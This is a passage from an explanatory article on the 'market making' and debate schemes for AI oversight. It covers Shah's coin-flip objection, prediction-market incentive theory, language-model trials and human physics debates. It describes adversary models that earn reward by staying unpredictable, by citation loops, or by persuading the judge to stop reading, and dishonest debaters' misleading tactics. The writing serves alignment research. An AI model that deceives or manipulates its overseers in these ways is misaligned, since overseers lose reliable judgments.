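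But the induction describes a predictor that has finished learning. During learning, the judge accepts the predictor's answers for the halves, right or wrong. If the predictor gets each addition right 99% of the time, independently of the others, all seven additions needed to total eight numbers are right about 93% of the time. For 1,024 numbers, the chance that every addition is right is about 1 in 29,000. A wrong subtotal leads the judge to a wrong total, which the predictor is then trained to repeat.

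Correct answers might still spread from short lists to long ones. A judge who knows that a half-trained predictor does better on easy questions should give more weight to statements that cite its answers to those questions. If the predictor's total for all the numbers but the last is 143, and the last is 12, then 155 is a more believable total than one the adversary gets by subtracting from the predicted total of a longer list.

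The two rules for sums always cite shorter lists, so the citations must end at single numbers. Without that restriction they can go round in a circle:

- 8 − 5 = 2, because the predictor says that 2 + 5 = 8.
- 2 + 5 = 8, because the predictor says that 8 − 5 = 2.

Each line follows from the other, and both are false. That is obvious in this example, but with long equations a judge might be able to check the algebra but not the numbers. A debate opponent can point out a short loop, but here each half of the loop belongs to a different question, so neither transcript shows that anything is wrong.

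The loop might not last in practice. There are many other ways to work out 8 − 5, and the adversary earns a reward as soon as it finds one that gives 3. For the error to persist, all of them would have to fail in the same way. The judge could also accept a citation only if the cited question is simpler than the one under discussion. In theory that is possible for anything a computer can work out. But it isn't clear which questions are simpler than "Is this medical advice good?", and a person may not be able to tell.

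A third remedy is to check some of the citations by running the full procedure on the cited question. *Of arguments and wagers* (Christiano 2020, first written in 2014) describes a scheme that uses bets to decide which claims to check. Alice and Bob bet on what Judy would believe if she heard them out. Suppose each will risk $2 to win $1. Judy can take both bets and hear the argument. Whatever she decides, she collects $2 from the loser, pays $1 to the winner and keeps $1 for her time. If their odds nearly agree, she uses the odds and skips the argument.

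Alice and Bob can bet in the same way on any smaller claim. If they disagree about the number of trees in North America, they can split the count by country, then into east and west of the Mississippi, and so on down to a single hill. Christiano also suggests replacing the dollars with points that each stand for a minute of Judy's attention. With N similar claims in dispute, no bet should risk more than 1/√N of all the points (a tenth for 100 claims), so that luck doesn't matter too much. The scheme depends on somebody being willing to bet on the truth. In market making, that would have to be the adversary, which does so only when the truth moves the forecast.

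### When the forecast settles for the wrong reason

The adversary's statement can also target the judge's behaviour instead of the question. It might persuade the judge to give an extreme answer and ignore everything that follows. The forecast then settles because the judge has stopped reading, even if there are arguments left to make. Telling the judge to run out of the room would have the same effect if the judge obeyed. This strategy would also work in a debate if the first speaker could persuade the judge to ignore the rest.

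Less drastic tricks are easier to undo. The adversary might say that it picked two of 100 numbers at random and got 20 and 30, so the total should be about 2,500. If it picked two of the largest, the true total could be 1,000. A later statement can expose this, and a predictor that expects the correction won't move its forecast. Hubinger would make exposure easier by letting each adversary question a saved copy of the previous one. But the correction has to fit within the T statements, and the adversary may still profit if it chooses its statements at random to stay unpredictable.

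The stopping point matters even when the statements are honest. If training always stops after T statements, the predictor learns to predict the judge's belief at that point, even if that belief is still changing. In the exclusive-or question with ten features, the judge's belief was 95% after five surprises and 4% after six, so the answer would depend on whether T was 5 or 6.

Training could instead run until the forecast settles and leave out questions that take too long, but then the predictor wouldn't be trained on any slow questions before people start to use it. Suppose every training question settled within forty statements. A predictor that forecasts the judge's settled view would have the same training loss as one that forecasts the judge's view after fifty statements. The two might give very different answers to a question that takes five thousand statements to settle, and the developers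 couldn't tell from the training data which one they had trained.

Some important questions are probably that slow to settle. An educated person in 1690 could have asked whether liberal democracy was a good idea, and after more than three centuries of further argument, people still disagree about parts of the answer. Whether to hand power to an AI-based government could be a similar question, except that the people asking might need the answer within days.

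### A trial with language models

Nobody had tested market making when Hubinger proposed it. Holmes (2024), in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, showed that openly available language models could fill the roles in the procedure, but left out the training steps. Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, ran the procedure on a larger scale, prompting sixteen models from three families without training them.

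In each run, one model played both market maker and trader. As market maker, it made a claim, explained it and gave a probability. As trader, it wrote an argument meant to shift that probability as far as possible. The market maker then judged again after seeing the trader's arguments. A run ended after ten judgments, or earlier if the last three probabilities lay within 0.2 of each other. Gho and colleagues compared the accuracy of the first and last judgments on five sets of questions. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, Scruples contains everyday dilemmas from online forums, CommonsenseQA 2.0 tests general knowledge, and two parts of ETHICS test moral intuitions and ideas of fairness. The table shows the average change in accuracy for each family, in percentage points.

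| Models | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS, commonsense | ETHICS, justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (5 models) | +2.74 | +1.19 | +0.99 | +1.77 | −0.31 |
| Qwen3 (7 models) | +6.08 | +6.05 | +6.67 | +6.05 | +9.99 |
| Llama 3 (4 models) | +5.00 | +1.14 | +0.89 | +0.66 | −0.86 |

(For the GPT models on justice, the paper prints −1.00, but its five individual figures average −0.31.)

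Most of the gain comes from the Qwen3 models, which got worse in only 2 of 35 comparisons, while the others got worse in 20 of 45. The Llama average on TruthfulQA comes almost entirely from the largest model, which gained 17 points, while the other three gained 1 point on average. Gho and colleagues think that medium-sized models benefit most because small ones can't use the arguments and large ones have less room to improve. That fits Qwen3 on the justice questions, where the 14-billion-parameter model gained 20 points and the largest gained 0.4, but not on Scruples, where the largest Qwen3 model gained more than any other. Gho and colleagues also report that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate, although debate sometimes produced larger gains over its own starting point.

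None of this tests Hubinger's main claims. There was no judge, and the market maker gave its own opinion instead of forecasting a judge's. Neither loss function was used, so the results can't show whether training would reach a stable forecast or whether that forecast would be true. The trader was no stronger than the model it argued with, and Gho and colleagues assumed that it argued in good faith. Their stopping rule is also loose, since a market maker that goes from 0.45 to 0.6 and back to 0.45 counts as settled even though its answer changed twice.

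The comparison with the first judgment also doesn't show how much the trader helped, because a model might improve just by reconsidering its answer several times. In Hubinger's design, the first judgment is the one that matters, because once the developers discard the adversary, the predictor has to give the settled answer immediately. Gho and colleagues instead used the first judgment as the baseline and measured how much better the model did with the trader still present.

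## The coin-flip example, in which the adversary profits by staying unpredictable

Hubinger expected that a fully trained predictor would give the judge's final answer immediately, leaving the adversary nothing to earn. In the discussion under *AI safety via market making*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used a coin-flip example to object that an adversary can keep earning if it makes the judge's final answer depend on chance.

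### A hundred coins, ten of them shown

Someone flips N coins, and the question is how many came up heads. The predictor and the adversary can see all of them. The judge sees only the coins that the adversary reveals, one per statement for T statements, and then answers with

heads seen + half the number of unseen coins

This is the right average for fair coins if the adversary picks them without regard to which face is up. With 100 coins, the judge's answer starts at 50, and each coin shown moves it by 0.5. If the first coin is heads, the answer rises to 50.5, because that coin counted as a half before and counts as one now. If it is tails, the answer falls to 49.5.

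Shah's adversary always reveals a random coin it hasn't shown yet. The predictor knows how every coin landed but not which ones the judge will see, so its best single prediction is the average of the judge's possible final answers. Suppose the adversary's reward is the size of the change in that prediction.

Shah says only that the predictor's swing is slightly smaller than the judge's and approaches 0.5 as N grows, but its exact size can be calculated. Score heads as x = +1 and tails as x = −1. After k coins, let S be the sum of the scores shown and m the average score of the coins still hidden. The predictor expects each of the remaining T − k coins to score m on average, so its forecast is

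N/2 + ½ [ S + (T − k) m ]

Revealing a coin adds x to S and uses up a turn. It also changes the average of the hidden coins to ((N − k)m − x)/(N − k − 1). Subtracting the old forecast from the new one and simplifying gives the swing:

½ |x − m| × (N − T)/(N − k − 1)

With 100 coins, ten turns and as many heads as tails, the first swing is ½ × 90/99, or about 0.45. It is less than 0.5 because a coin that shows heads now leaves slightly fewer heads for later turns. The swings grow to about 0.5 by the last turn, and the adversary gains about 4.8 in total. More training wouldn't help the predictor avoid these swings, because the only information it lacks is the adversary's random choices.

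The forecast is also far from the truth. If 70 of the coins are heads, on average the judge will see seven heads among ten coins and count half of the other 90, so the predictor opens with 7 + 45 = 52. In general, the opening forecast moves only T/N of the way from 50 to the true number, which is a tenth here. Fair coins would rarely give 70 heads, but with 55 the forecast would be 50.5, and the user would also learn very little from that.

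Hubinger's reward for open questions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between successive forecasts, so the adversary earns reward only by being unpredictable. If the predictor gives the correct probabilities for the judge's final answer at every step, the adversary's total reward equals, on average, the entropy of that answer, a standard measure of how uncertain it was at the start. The total is about 1.8 (in natural logarithms) for ten random coins from a balanced hundred. It is 0 if the predictor can foresee the adversary's effect on the judge, whether or not the judge reaches the truth.

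### Three adversaries with time to show every coin

The judge's limit of ten coins is only one of the problems. Suppose there are 100 coins and 100 turns (T = N = 100), and 70 of the coins are heads. The table compares three adversaries, each paired with a predictor that has learned that adversary's habits.

| Adversary | Opening forecast | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|
| shows every coin | 70 | none |
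| at each turn, shows a random coin or says nothing, with equal probability | 60 | positive |
| shows all the heads, then says nothing | 85 | none |

The first adversary behaves as Hubinger hopes, and the predictor gives the true count from the start. The second adversary shows about 50 coins, of which about 35 are heads, and the judge adds 25 heads for the 50 coins still hidden, so the predictor's forecast starts at 60. This adversary's reward comes from the predictor's uncertainty about which coins the judge will see and how many. At the first turn, showing a coin moves the forecast by 0.25, to 60.25 or 59.75. Showing nothing moves it by 0.1, to 59.9, because the predictor had already allowed for the chance that the adversary would show a coin.

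The third adversary earns nothing and leaves the judge with a worse answer than the second does. The judge sees 70 heads and counts half of the 30 hidden coins as heads, though all 30 are tails. The predictor predicts this error, so the forecast never moves. A stable forecast is therefore not evidence of a correct one when the judge doesn't ask why a coin has stayed hidden.

Shah was less sure about this case than about the one with few turns. He expected that an adversary with enough time to show everything would still learn to sometimes say nothing, because otherwise the predictor would learn the true count and the payments would stop.

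### When no fixed strategy can last

Shah also gave a general condition under which market making has no equilibrium in fixed strategies. The condition is that the adversary can always say something that changes the judge's answer, even when that answer is true. If the adversary always made the same statements, the predictor would forecast the result exactly and the adversary would earn nothing. The adversary could then earn something by switching to a statement that changes the answer, but once the predictor learned to expect that statement, the adversary would have a reason to switch again.

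Shah thinks the condition probably holds for most questions. Hubinger again answered that a later statement can undo a misleading one. But in the coin game, only revealing more coins can undo the effect of a biased selection, and after ten turns 90 coins are still hidden.

As Shah points out, the procedure isn't strictly a game yet. Training rewards the adversary for each statement separately, even though each statement changes the situation in which it makes the next. One way to define an equilibrium is to treat the adversary at each turn as a separate player who maximizes only that turn's reward, and to require the predictor's forecasts to be correct on average given what all these players do.

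Defined this way, the coin game closely resembles matching pennies. The adversary sees the coins, so it can choose which face to show. The table shows how the adversary's payment on the first of ten turns, when 70 of the 100 coins are heads, depends on what the predictor expects it to do throughout the game.

| What the predictor expects | Opening forecast | Payment for showing heads | Payment for showing tails |
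|---|---|---|---|
| a random coin every time | 52 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| heads every time | 55 | 0 | 1 |
| tails every time | 45 | 1 | 0 |
| heads or tails with equal probability | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The adversary is the Mismatcher, because its reward is highest when it shows the face the predictor doesn't expect. Even Shah's random choice of coins isn't stable. Tails are rarer than heads, so they surprise the predictor more, and an adversary that noticed this would switch to showing only tails. The two faces give the adversary equal rewards only in the last row. Unlike the Matcher, the predictor doesn't need to randomize, because it can forecast the midpoint.

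Working backwards from the last turn shows that the last row is the only equilibrium as long as the adversary can't run out of either face. The predictor then opens with 50 for any hundred coins that include at least ten heads and ten tails. A judge who hadn't seen any of the coins would also say 50, so the predictor's answer at equilibrium contains no information about the coins, even though the predictor can see all of them.

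Debate does no better if the debaters can only reveal coins. With five turns each, one of Kovařík and Carey's debaters would show five heads and the other would show five tails, which also leaves the judge's estimate at 50. If the debaters could make claims about the number of heads in each half of the row, as in the addition game, they could trace a false count to a single coin in at most seven halvings.

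### Whether a short-sighted adversary would stay silent

Hubinger's main reply was that an adversary that stays silent at random isn't myopic. Shah disagreed, comparing whole strategies, each paired with the predictor it would produce. Always showing a coin earns nothing at any turn, because the predictor learns to expect it, while showing a coin only some of the time earns something at every turn. A myopic adversary, which cares only about its present payment, should therefore prefer the second strategy.

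Hubinger thinks this comparison includes effects that a myopic adversary would ignore. The predictor makes its forecast before the adversary speaks, so nothing the adversary says can change that forecast. The adversary's strategy did shape the predictor, but through earlier rounds of training. A myopic adversary, in Hubinger's sense, takes the predictor as given and picks the statement with the highest immediate reward.

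Hubinger compares the two views to theories of rational choice. Causal decision theory rates an action by what it brings about, which is the kind of myopia he wants. Evidential decision theory rates an action by what one should expect to be true after learning that one has chosen it. Updateless decision theory recommends the policy that would have been best to adopt in advance. An adversary that follows either of the last two theories could stay silent now because adversaries that do so tend to face predictors that are easier to surprise. Hubinger rules this out for a reason that also applies outside market making. He thinks that a myopic system that takes such non-causal connections into account can still be deceptive, whereas a fully causal one can't.

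To see what a causally myopic adversary would do in the coin game, suppose again that there are 100 coins, 70 of them heads, and 100 turns. The predictor has adapted to an adversary that shows a random coin with probability p at every turn and otherwise says nothing. The opening forecast is 50 + 20p. At the first turn, a coin moves the forecast by ½(1 − p), whether it shows heads or tails, and silence moves it by 0.2p.

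| Probability of showing a coin | Opening forecast | Payment for a coin | Payment for silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 71% | 64.3 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 95% | 69 | 0.025 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 70 | 0 | 0.20 |

The first row supports Hubinger. If the adversary stays silent half the time, revealing a coin earns more reward than silence, so an adversary that takes the predictor as given should be silent less often. But the lower rows support Shah. Silence becomes more surprising as it becomes rarer, and once the adversary reveals a coin more than about 71% of the time, silence earns more reward. A causally myopic adversary would then start to withhold coins, even though it ignores how its strategy affects the predictor.

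### Full disclosure with the predictor held fixed

The last row of the table seems to conflict with the idea that full disclosure leaves nothing to earn. If the adversary always shows a coin, the predictor always predicts 70 and every payment is zero. Whether the adversary could earn more by staying silent depends on how the predictor would respond to silence, which it has never seen.

Suppose the predictor repeats 70 whatever happens, and the developers base the last payment on an extra forecast instead of the judge's answer. Then every move earns the adversary zero. Full disclosure is an equilibrium because no other move earns more, but the adversary could drift into silence without lowering its payoff, and the predictor would then have to learn the consequences.

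The equilibrium no longer exists if the adversary's last reward depends on the judge's actual answer, which Hubinger's procedure also allows. After 99 turns, the judge has seen every coin but one. If the hidden coin is heads, the judge has seen 69 heads and will answer 69.5 unless the adversary shows that coin. The forecast is 70, so the adversary gets nothing for showing the coin and 0.5 for hiding it.

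It also disappears if the predictor accounts for silence. One silent turn at the start leaves 99 turns for 100 coins, so the judge will miss one. If the adversary shows random coins from then on, the average final answer is 69.8, and a predictor that accounts for this lowers its forecast by 0.2, which is the reward for silence in the last row. A predictor would probably learn this, because an adversary that is still learning tries moves that it later gives up.

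Extra turns reduce the forecast's error. The smallest case has one coin, showing heads, and one turn. The judge will say 1 if the adversary shows the coin and ½ if it doesn't. At equilibrium the adversary shows the coin half the time, the forecast is ¾, and either move scores ¼. With two turns, an adversary that stays silent at first can still show the coin on the second turn, so the opening forecast rises to 7/8. Each further turn halves the remaining error.

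The forecast also approaches the truth for larger numbers of coins, but this takes more turns than there are coins. With 70 heads among 100 coins, an adversary that can choose which face to show reveals heads and tails equally often until it runs out of tails, after about 60 turns. On each later turn, it either shows one of the remaining 40 heads or says nothing, with equal probability. After 100 turns, it has shown about 20 of those 40 heads, and the forecast is about 60. Getting close to 70 takes roughly 150 turns.

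So causal myopia doesn't guarantee the truth in this game, even when the judge has time to see every coin. These calculations somewhat support Hubinger's preference for running the procedure until the forecast settles rather than for a fixed number of turns. But doing so can't help a judge who can look at only ten coins.

### A judge with a better rule

If the judge instead applied Hubinger's rules for sums to the coins, a trained predictor would give the true count immediately. Shah grants that the judge has a strategy that solves the coin game, but he doubts that people could find such a strategy for every question they might want to ask. His judge's rule also seems more natural for someone who has just seen a few coins.

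Hubinger also suggested a more general use of citations. To undo a misleading argument, the adversary could ask the predictor whether the judge should be convinced by it. If the predictor's most likely answer is no, a single statement citing this answer could be enough, even if the full rebuttal wouldn't fit in the transcript. Shah accepted that market making could in the limit solve any problem a computer can, if the judge trusts the predictor and training doesn't break down. But a half-trained predictor may be wrong about the misleading argument, just as it may be wrong about a subtotal.

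### What training would do

Shah asked how one would train an adversary to have the causal kind of myopia. Hubinger would start with a policy gradient method, which makes an action more likely when it has earned more than average. Such a method takes the predictor's forecasts as given, so it doesn't reward an adversary for its long-run effect on the predictor. He acknowledged that this only avoids an incentive against myopia and doesn't guarantee myopia. For a guarantee, he would rely on the inspections and cross-questioning already in his proposal, though he said it was still largely unknown whether they would work.

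In the table of silences, a policy gradient method would make silence rarer at 50% and more common at 95%, but it wouldn't necessarily settle in between. Because the predictor takes time to adapt, the adversary can overshoot, and the two can cycle as players of matching pennies do. The payments also change from turn to turn, so no single probability suits the whole run.

As a test, Shah asked whether the predictor in the coin game would end up reporting the true number of heads, given unlimited data, model capacity and exploration. He guessed that it wouldn't. He thought one could prove that debaters trained against each other converge to equilibrium, because their game is zero-sum. He also expected a proof that iterated amplification converges to the truth in the coin game. In iterated amplification, a model learns to imitate a person who can consult copies of the model.

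He said he might write some simple code to try the experiment, but no simulation of the coin game seems to have been published. The AI Alignment Forum's page *Market making (AI safety technique)* lists only three posts on the subject, and none has a title that suggests a simulation. Neither Holmes nor Gho and colleagues trained their models, so their trials can't show where training would lead.

The stopping rule that Gho and colleagues used would also fail to detect Shah's adversary. If the count of heads is converted to a scale from 0 to 1, a swing of 0.45 heads is a change of 0.0045, far below the rule's threshold of 0.2. The coin game would therefore stop after the third prediction, while the adversary was still earning a payment for every coin.

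## Traders paid for moving a price

Shah's adversary keeps earning reward because its reward depends only on how far the forecast moves. In some prediction markets, traders also earn money by moving a forecast, but only if the move turns out to have improved it. Economists and computer scientists have worked out when such traders reveal what they know and when they withhold it.

### What one revision earns

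Robin Hanson's market scoring rule keeps a single current probability for an event, and any trader may replace it with a new one. Once people know whether the event happened, a trader who changed the probability from p to p′ receives

b ln p′ − b ln p if it happened, and b ln(1 − p′) − b ln(1 − p) if it didn't

The number b sets the size of the stakes and is 1 in the examples here. Suppose the market starts at 0.5, Alice moves it to 0.8, and Bob then moves it to 0.6.

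| Revision | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, 0.5 to 0.8 | +0.470 | −0.916 |
| Bob, 0.8 to 0.6 | −0.288 | +0.693 |
| Both together | +0.182 | −0.223 |

If Alice believes 0.8, she expects to earn 0.193 by moving the market there. If she exaggerated and moved it to 0.95, she would expect only 0.053. If she had no information and thought 0.5 was right, she would expect to lose 0.223 by moving it to 0.8.

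An honest trader's expected profit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities. Hubinger's adversary receives the same amount on open questions, but receives it whether or not the new forecast is better, whereas Alice loses money if she misleads the market and nobody trades on her mistake.

The last row depends only on where the probability starts and ends. A trader acting alone therefore gains nothing by moving it back and forth and, unlike in Grace's scheme, earns nothing extra by splitting evidence into small pieces. The sponsor who funds the market can lose at most ln 2, or 0.693, on a yes-or-no question that starts at 0.5.

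### When traders speak at once and when they wait

A trader who trades only once does best by reporting honestly. One who will trade again might hide information, or bet against it to mislead the others and profit from correcting the price later. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, showed that the outcome depends on how the traders' pieces of private information, called signals, are related.

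In the simplest case, Alice trades first, then Bob, then Alice again. If the final price reflects everything they know, their combined expected profit is fixed. Alice therefore wants to use her first trade to leave Bob as little profit as possible.

Chen and colleagues give the example of a batch of products made from good or poor materials. A product breaks in its first month with probability 1% if the materials are good and 10% if they are poor. Each buyer knows only whether their own product broke. These signals are conditionally independent, because once the quality is known, learning that one product broke doesn't change the probability that another did.

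Suppose the two qualities are equally likely at first. A buyer whose product breaks can move the probability of poor materials from 50% to 91%, for an expected profit of 0.39. If another buyer has already reported a breakage, the second buyer can move the probability only from 91% to 99%, for an expected profit of 0.06. The second buyer earns less because the two signals overlap, and the first buyer to report is paid for the information they share.

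In general, Bob's expected profit here is the uncertainty that remains about his signal after Alice's move, minus an amount she can't affect. She leaves the least uncertainty by reporting honestly. Chen and colleagues prove that, with any number of traders and turns, the only equilibrium is for every trader to report honestly at the first opportunity.

Signals can also be independent of each other before the outcome is known but together determine it, as votes determine an election. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold one bit, which is 1 with probability 0.6, and the market is on whether exactly one bit is 1. The price starts at 0.48. If Alice reports honestly, she moves the price to 0.4 when her bit is 1 and to 0.6 when her bit is 0. Bob can then infer her bit from the price and move the price to the correct value, 0 or 1.

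| Alice's choice | Alice's expected profit | Bob's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| reports on her first turn | 0.019 | 0.673 |
| waits for her second turn | 0.673 | 0.019 |

Each bit is worth little alone and much more once the other is known, so both traders want to go last. Chen and colleagues showed that immediate honesty is not an equilibrium for such signals, but left open whether any equilibrium exists. Gao, Zhang and Chen (2013), in *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act*, found all the equilibria for a fixed number of turns. Each trader waits to reveal their information until everyone whose last turn comes earlier has finished. The information still comes out, because each trader does best by being honest on their last turn, but until then the price may reflect very little of it.

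Chen and colleagues prove that if trading never has to end, no equilibrium reveals all the traders' information within a finite number of trades. They propose paying less for later trades. With this discount, the price at every equilibrium approaches the one that reflects all the information, at a rate that depends on the size of the discount and on how much more the signals are worth together than separately. The discount may have to be severe. In the example above, Alice would report first only if waiting cut her payment by more than 97%.

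Many real signals fit neither pattern. Gao and colleagues show that some of these markets have honest equilibria, but don't find a general rule. *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (2020) reduces the three-turn game to the question of how much Alice should let Bob learn from her first move. The best way of signalling she could commit to in advance is also part of an equilibrium without commitment, up to a negligible error. Glazer and Rubinstein's three-error rule was likewise both the best choice with commitment and part of an equilibrium without it.

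### Two fair bits and a price that never moves

Now suppose the bits are fair. The price starts at 1/2, and Alice's own estimate is 1/2 whichever bit she holds. She would lose 0.020 on average by moving the price to 0.6, so she leaves it alone. Bob learns nothing from this, and he is in the same position. The price can stay at 1/2 forever, although the two traders together know the answer.

Alice could reveal her bit to Bob by moving the price to 0.51 if it is 1 and to 0.49 if it is 0. That would cost her only 0.0002 on average, but if Bob understood the hint, he would collect the whole profit of about 0.693. Neither trader gains by giving the other a hint.

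Traders who always reported their honest estimates would also leave the price at 1/2, so bluffing doesn't cause this deadlock. The deadlock is consistent with the result of Gao and colleagues, who assume that each signal changes the estimate even when nobody has seen the others, because a fair bit in an exclusive-or doesn't meet that condition.

In 2012 the economist Michael Ostrovsky gave a condition that rules out such deadlocks. A security is an asset whose final value depends on the facts, such as a share that pays $1 if exactly one bit is 1. It is separable unless some assignment of probabilities to the possible facts would lead every trader to the same estimate v, whatever information each one receives, even though the security might not be worth v. The exclusive-or security isn't separable, because with fair bits both traders always estimate 1/2 while the true value is 0 or 1.

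Ostrovsky proved that if a security is separable, its price approaches the value implied by the traders' combined information at every equilibrium. If the security isn't separable, there is an equilibrium for some probabilities where the price doesn't approach that value. Traders can still reveal their information in such cases, as they do by the end of the three-turn game when the bits are 1 with probability 0.6. Gao and colleagues add that nobody had shown whether such markets, with unlimited trading, have an equilibrium.

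Many ordinary questions are separable. Suppose each trader knows one number, and the security's value never falls when the total of these numbers rises. In a deadlock, no trader's number would change the expected value, so the value would be uncorrelated with each number and therefore with the total. But unless the value is constant, it must be positively correlated with the total. The traders can therefore deadlock only if the value is already certain.

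This covers the number of heads among a hundred coins, if each trader has seen one coin. It also covers whether an aircraft passed all ten safety checks, a question that a debate got wrong when each side could reveal only five results. The market does better because every trader who holds a result gets a turn.

### What this means for an adversary paid by the swing

The exclusive-or market stalls, as the forecast did in the game with two lamps, because revealing either fact earns nothing until someone has revealed the other. In other markets short-sightedness helps, because a trader who ignores future profits reports honestly at once, even when a far-sighted trader would wait. Hubinger wanted a myopic adversary for much the same reason, but his payment rule doesn't make honesty profitable.

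The larger difference is that Chen and colleagues assume the event has an outcome that trading can't affect and that everyone eventually learns. Hubinger's forecast is settled by the judge's verdict, which the adversary can influence. The theorem about separable securities therefore doesn't guarantee that a market on the judge's opinion will converge to the truth.

### Paying for evidence when nobody learns the answer

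Some recent designs try to pay for information without waiting for the truth to be revealed. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier scheme that ends at random after any report and pays earlier participants according to how well they predicted the final report. Honest reporting is an equilibrium in that scheme, but the market settles on a participant's belief. The paper's own design lets traders submit evidence as well as probabilities, and the market can settle on the evidence.

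They modify the logarithmic rule by making b smaller as the total quality of the evidence rises. A trader who changes the probability of the eventual outcome from p to p′, and whose evidence lowers b from b₁ to b₂, receives

b₂ ln p′ − b₁ ln p

The logarithms are negative, so lowering b earns the trader money even if they leave the price alone. If the price is 0.5 and new evidence lowers b from 1 to 0.9, the trader earns 0.069 whatever the outcome. At a price of 0.95, the same fall in b would earn only 0.020 on average, because the outcome is already nearly certain.

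Hossain and colleagues show that if the event has an outside outcome, a trader does strictly best by reporting honestly and submitting all their evidence, and that the sponsor's loss has a fixed limit. But their proof covers only one visit by each trader, so it doesn't rule out the waiting that Gao and colleagues found among traders who return.

When there is no outside outcome, the market stops after collecting K pieces of evidence. Their main example is a market on which language model is better at a task, where each piece of evidence is a test question with its answer. The market then draws a winner at random, with probabilities proportional to

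exp(share of the evidence that supports the model / τ)

The constant τ, called the temperature, controls how much the evidence matters. Because evidence affects the result, a trader may now want to withhold it. Hossain and colleagues prove that a high enough temperature keeps the gain from withholding within any chosen limit, however small.

Tightening the limit on a trader's influence makes the better model less likely to win. Suppose the market needs 1,000 questions and the largest trader holds 100. At τ = 1, withholding them can change either model's chance of winning by at most 5 percentage points. If one model answers 90% of the questions correctly and the other 30%, the better one wins only 65% of the time. At τ = 0.1 it would win 99.8% of the time, but the guaranteed limit on the trader's influence would rise to 50 points. Hossain and colleagues accept that the result becomes less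 decisive, but reply that the organiser can ignore the draw and look at the collected evidence instead.

Traders could also submit false or repeated evidence, so someone has to check it. Hossain and colleagues propose a language model as judge, with traders staking money to challenge its decisions when there is no outside outcome. They admit the judge remains a single point of failure and the scheme needs much more work before it could handle real money. They also leave out the cost of finding evidence. The paper contains proofs but no trials with language models.

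For events with an outside outcome, they would measure the quality of new evidence by how far it moves the judge's probabilities. This seems to bring back the problem of paying for swings. If one item moves the judge from 0.5 to 0.9 and a second moves it back to 0.5, the measured quality rises by 0.88, but if a trader submits both at once, it doesn't rise. The proof assumes that quality depends only on which evidence the market has collected, but this measure also depends on the order in which the evidence arrived.

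### Judging each statement with hindsight

*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) generalises market making while keeping more of the scoring rule. Copies of one AI system take turns adding information, and after each addition a person notes what they would now decide. When no copy has anything worthwhile to add, the person uses all the information to estimate how much each addition improved the decision. Each copy receives that amount minus the cost of its information.

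In one example, an event has a 10% probability. A claim raises it to 40%, but a further fact lowers it to 20%. If a person scores the claim as soon as they hear it, it seems to be worth 0.31 on the logarithmic scale. The claim and the further fact together seem to be worth only 0.04, so an informed seller would withhold the further fact.

Under the new rule, another copy can supply the missing fact. The person then uses the final probability of 20% to score both steps. The move from 10% to 40% scores −0.05, and the correction from 40% to 20% scores +0.09. A misleading statement now loses points, as a misleading trade would lose money in a prediction market, but it is scored against the person's final belief instead of the truth.

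Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh characterise the equilibrium by working backwards. The first copy makes a statement that no later copy can gain by adding to, given the further replies that could follow, and the later copies say nothing. Among such statements, the first copy picks the one the person values most after hearing it. This result requires that another copy can always join, because any fixed number of copies might collude to raise their total reward.

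They have built a working server for a related market but report no measurements of how language models behave in it. In this market, a language model inspects information on a buyer's behalf and can consult the market again before deciding what to buy. It must retain what it bought at each stage. For example, someone choosing what to eat who has read that raw legumes are toxic also needs to know that boiling removes the toxins.

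Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that the training mechanism doesn't always produce the best information. Suppose a person is about to choose the worse of two options, and a fact would change their mind. A second fact seems to refute the first, and a third shows that the refutation is wrong. The first two facts cost little to supply, but the third costs 100, and the right choice is worth only 1 more than the wrong one. No copy will supply the third fact, so the refutation would stand. The first copy therefore withholds the first fact, and the person makes the wrong choice. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to show that the loss can never exceed the cost of defending the right answer, but they haven't proved it.

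## Arguments too large for either side to check

In the last example, nobody corrected a wrong choice because supplying the necessary fact cost too much. Debaters have a similar problem when finding the flaw in an argument takes more work than either side can do. Researchers at OpenAI ran into this problem in 2019 and 2020, when they had people debate physics questions.

### Physics debates between people

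The debaters were researchers and contractors, who stood in for AI systems that know more than the judge. In each debate, one defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need careful reasoning but little mathematics. One problem is to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time, after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

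The early debates were not on track to reach that target. Crowdworkers rushed through the transcripts, but the debates remained unreliable even when capable, motivated judges spent about an hour on them and could talk to the debaters. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest side pretended not to understand and asked a question of its own. Dishonest debaters also broke problems down into claims that were each true but together led to the wrong answer. The honest debater then had to attack this breakdown instead of giving a better one.

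Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (December 2020), list the rules that the team added in response, including these:

| Dishonest tactic | Rule |
|---|---|
| steering away from the weak part of an argument | each round covers one disputed claim, and the last round decides the debate |
| making true claims with a misleading implication | debaters may also dispute which answer the claims support |
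| switching between meanings of a phrase | cross-examination |
| overstating a probability | the score depends on the probabilities that the debaters state |

The last rule is needed because a judge who only picks the better answer rewards overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the liar says 99.99%. The liar's number looks better 98% of the time. Under a logarithmic score, as used in prediction markets, the honest debater scores 0.086 higher on average, because the liar scores very badly in the other 2% of cases.

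### Questioning a copy that doesn't know the challenge

Cross-examination, the questioning of earlier copies, exposed the liar in the example of the primes up to 20. It might also help in cases like one of the physics debates, which concerned an iceberg that contains an air bubble and floats in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows.

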